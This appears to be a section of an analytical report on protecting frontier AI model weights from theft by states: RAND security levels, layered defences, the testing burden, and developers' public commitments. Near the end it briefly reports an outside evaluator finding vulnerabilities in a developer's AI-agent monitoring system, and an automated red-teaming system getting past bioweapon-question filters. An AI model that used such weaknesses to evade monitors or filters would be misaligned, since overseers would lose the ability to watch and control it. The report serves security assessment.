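Once a developer has eight layers, halving the chance of a shared weakness cuts the risk almost in half, while doubling the number of layers barely reduces it. The percentages are invented, but any realistic chance of a shared weakness is likely to be far higher than 0.4 percent. For example, one login system may control the guards' door passes, the engineers' accounts and the encryption keys. One supplier may have made the chips behind three of the layers, or one manager may be able to approve exceptions to all of them.

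In the SL5 Task Force's draft, Thiergart and colleagues require any network link between two secure sites to have two encryption devices in a row from different suppliers, a practice the NSA calls the "Rule of Two". If one supplier's product has a flaw, the other device still works. The two devices could still share a weakness if the same office issues the keys for both. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether even several such devices can secure a long-distance link against a state.

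Separate tests of each layer can't find a shared weakness, because testers who are given a way around seven layers have no reason to look for what those seven have in common. To find one, a developer would need a different exercise, such as giving testers the complete design and asking them to identify any person, supplier or piece of software that would open two or more layers if compromised, and then to demonstrate it. Attacks on the whole system are also useful for finding shared weaknesses, though they provide less information about any one defence.

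The arithmetic also assumes that the thief has to get through all the layers. RAND notes that weights can be stolen from a secure company if a less secure copy exists. If a forgotten backup has only two layers, and a state would beat each half the time, the overall risk is about 25 percent no matter how secure the main site is. A claim about a model has to cover every copy of it, so the evidence should include an inventory of the copies as well as the test results.

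Developers could rely less on the number of defensive layers if one layer were close to unbreakable. Gekker and colleagues describe a "secure weight module", a sealed device like the one RAND wanted for models in commercial use. Because it would offer only a few fixed functions, engineers might be able to prove mathematically that it never releases the weights. Such a proof would cover every possible input, not just the ones testers tried. The complete device is probably several years away, and Gekker and colleagues cite estimates of 18 months to four years for making hardware resistant to tampering by states. Even a perfect module would not stop a rival from training an imitation on the model's answers.

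### Whether "state-proof" means anything

People who write about AI risk often call for "state-proof" security, a term that RAND does not define. In one online debate about how to prepare for AI that speeds up AI research, a participant argued that developers would need state-proof security by the time research moved ten times faster. A critic with experience in formal security work replied that it does not exist. In the critic's view, documents that define security levels tend to confuse security with enforcing a policy, and a company could enforce its policy perfectly and still lose the weights if the policy was flawed.

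The first participant then defined state-proof security as security with an 80 to 90 percent chance of stopping a top-priority Chinese effort, meaning one of the country's three most important cyberattacks of the year, from stealing the weights within two years. The participant thought this was roughly what SL5 meant.

The definition is an improvement because it specifies the attacker, the period and the probability, so a claim that a system meets it could in principle turn out to be wrong. It is also considerably stronger than RAND's wording, which gives no period and requires only that a system could plausibly be claimed to stop "most" such operations. A system that stopped 60 percent of them would satisfy the word "most" but would not meet the definition.

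The critic accepted the clarification but still thought it unreasonable to expect two years of protection for a file that people are using. The critic's reasons were that RAND's measures don't cover some standard espionage techniques and that companies would never accept the network isolation and supplier restrictions. In the critic's experience, organisations that hear what a high level of assurance requires usually refuse, adopt something much weaker and call it equivalent. The critic leaned towards preparing for the consequences of a theft, but doubted that developers would do so, since they would first have to admit that their defences will probably fail.

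Neither side cited test results, and tests alone could not settle the matter. A developer would have to pass 14 full-strength exercises without a failure to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its chance of resisting an attack is at least 80 percent. Showing at least 90 percent would take 29. Each exercise would have to last two years, so running 14 one after another would take 28 years. Running them all at once would require 14,000 elite attackers.

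The definition is still useful for a developer that wants to argue from several kinds of evidence. The developer could estimate the chance that a state gains each foothold, support the later steps with tests, and publish how likely it thinks a shared weakness is. Critics could then dispute a particular number, which they cannot do with a phrase like "state-proof" alone. A developer that refuses to give any number has probably not worked one out.

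### What developers claim

Few developers currently claim they can resist attacks by states. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some commit to securing their weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to SL3. Others have made no public security commitment. The report found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, though a state that succeeded may have kept the theft secret.

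Where companies do mention states, the wording can be hard to test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's promise of controls that will make theft "extremely difficult for non-state actors, and eventually state-level actors". The promise takes effect only once the developer sees evidence that its models are good at certain dangerous tasks. It includes no date for "eventually" and no measure of difficulty, and the reviewers gave the framework zero for quantitative security thresholds. Google DeepMind's framework is more concrete in one respect. According to Gekker and colleagues, it specifies confidential computing, which protects data inside the chip during use, for the highest-risk models. An outsider could check whether this defence is in place, but that alone wouldn't show whether it would stop a state.

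Anthropic has published more detail than most and has consistently made modest claims about protection against states. In May 2025 it adopted a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), described in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Its policy at the time required a model to be "highly protected against non-state attackers" who tried to steal its weights. That same month, Anthropic narrowed its promise about insiders (Anthropic 2026). The policy had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and anyone a state had compromised. It therefore does not cover an agent on the staff, which an OC5 operation would probably use.

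Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in February, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" appears only among the industry recommendations, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following unilaterally. The policy recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that theft of their weights would not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. It does not specify what such an argument must contain, so a developer could offer test results, a list of controls or expert opinion. The policy had reached version 3.4 by July, and Anthropic's published summaries of the changes up to May do not mention any change to this recommendation.

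SL4 is an odd choice for the most capable models. For AI that can automate the work of top research teams, Anthropic wants the argument to cover even users backed by top-tier states, and expects this to require about SL4. But SL4 is meant for routine state operations, and a model that could automate AI research would be an obvious candidate for a state's short list of top priorities. Thiergart and colleagues treat a company approaching that point as the main case for SL5. A developer could therefore fully meet the SL4 definition and still have no argument that it could resist the attack it should most expect. One possible defence of the recommendation is that it concerns catastrophic harm, and a state might steal a model without causing any.

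This is more pressing because AI may automate such research before SL5 is achievable. In its roadmap of safety goals, updated in October 2026, Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could do so as soon as early 2027, while the SL5 Task Force hopes to make SL5 achievable in 2028 or 2029. In May Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments to see how much isolation would slow its researchers, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had not focused on physical security to match the isolation, so the prototypes are better evidence of the effect on productivity than of resistance to a state.

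Anthropic hopes its current protections leave it "highly protected against most attackers", but says it cannot assure any specific level of effectiveness against future ones. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security blog ai.rud.is, the protections are meant for criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, not states with new chains of zero-days. Anthropic told readers that no leading developer, itself included, currently meets the standard of resisting such states. It also expects the problem to get harder, because it keeps adding computing sites with uneven security and its measures against misuse make stealing the weights relatively more attractive.

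Little about the tests behind these claims is public. In October 2024 Anthropic planned to hire a range of outside red teams and penetration testers, simulate insider and supply-chain attacks, and test physical security. It called the plan non-binding and did not say how many exercises it would run or how strong the attackers would be. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that an automated red-teaming system had matched or beaten the best human entries in all 24 comparisons. The system's task was to get past filters on questions about biological weapons, so the result is not evidence about the security of weights.

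ai.rud.is reports that a staff member of METR, an independent evaluator, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, only some of which Anthropic has fixed. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use unreleased models for about two weeks. They did not reach any weights, but they were neither a state nor elite hackers. Anyone arguing that a developer meets SL4 would have to explain why the same kind of flaw could not occur closer to the weights.

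Outsiders can do little to check any of this. Gekker and colleagues found that regulators and companies still lack practical ways to verify compliance with AI security standards. They want researchers to study whether assessments find real vulnerabilities, whether different assessors reach the same result, and whether companies that score well suffer fewer incidents. Anthropic's August report lists ten controls on weights, but according to ai.rud.is, the company redacted the caveats on six of them without identifying which six. Anthropic has good reason to withhold details that could help attackers. It has also committed to embedding independent evaluators with deeper access to internal information. If that access included the red-team reports and the redacted caveats, the evaluators could publish a judgement on the company's claims without revealing the flaws.
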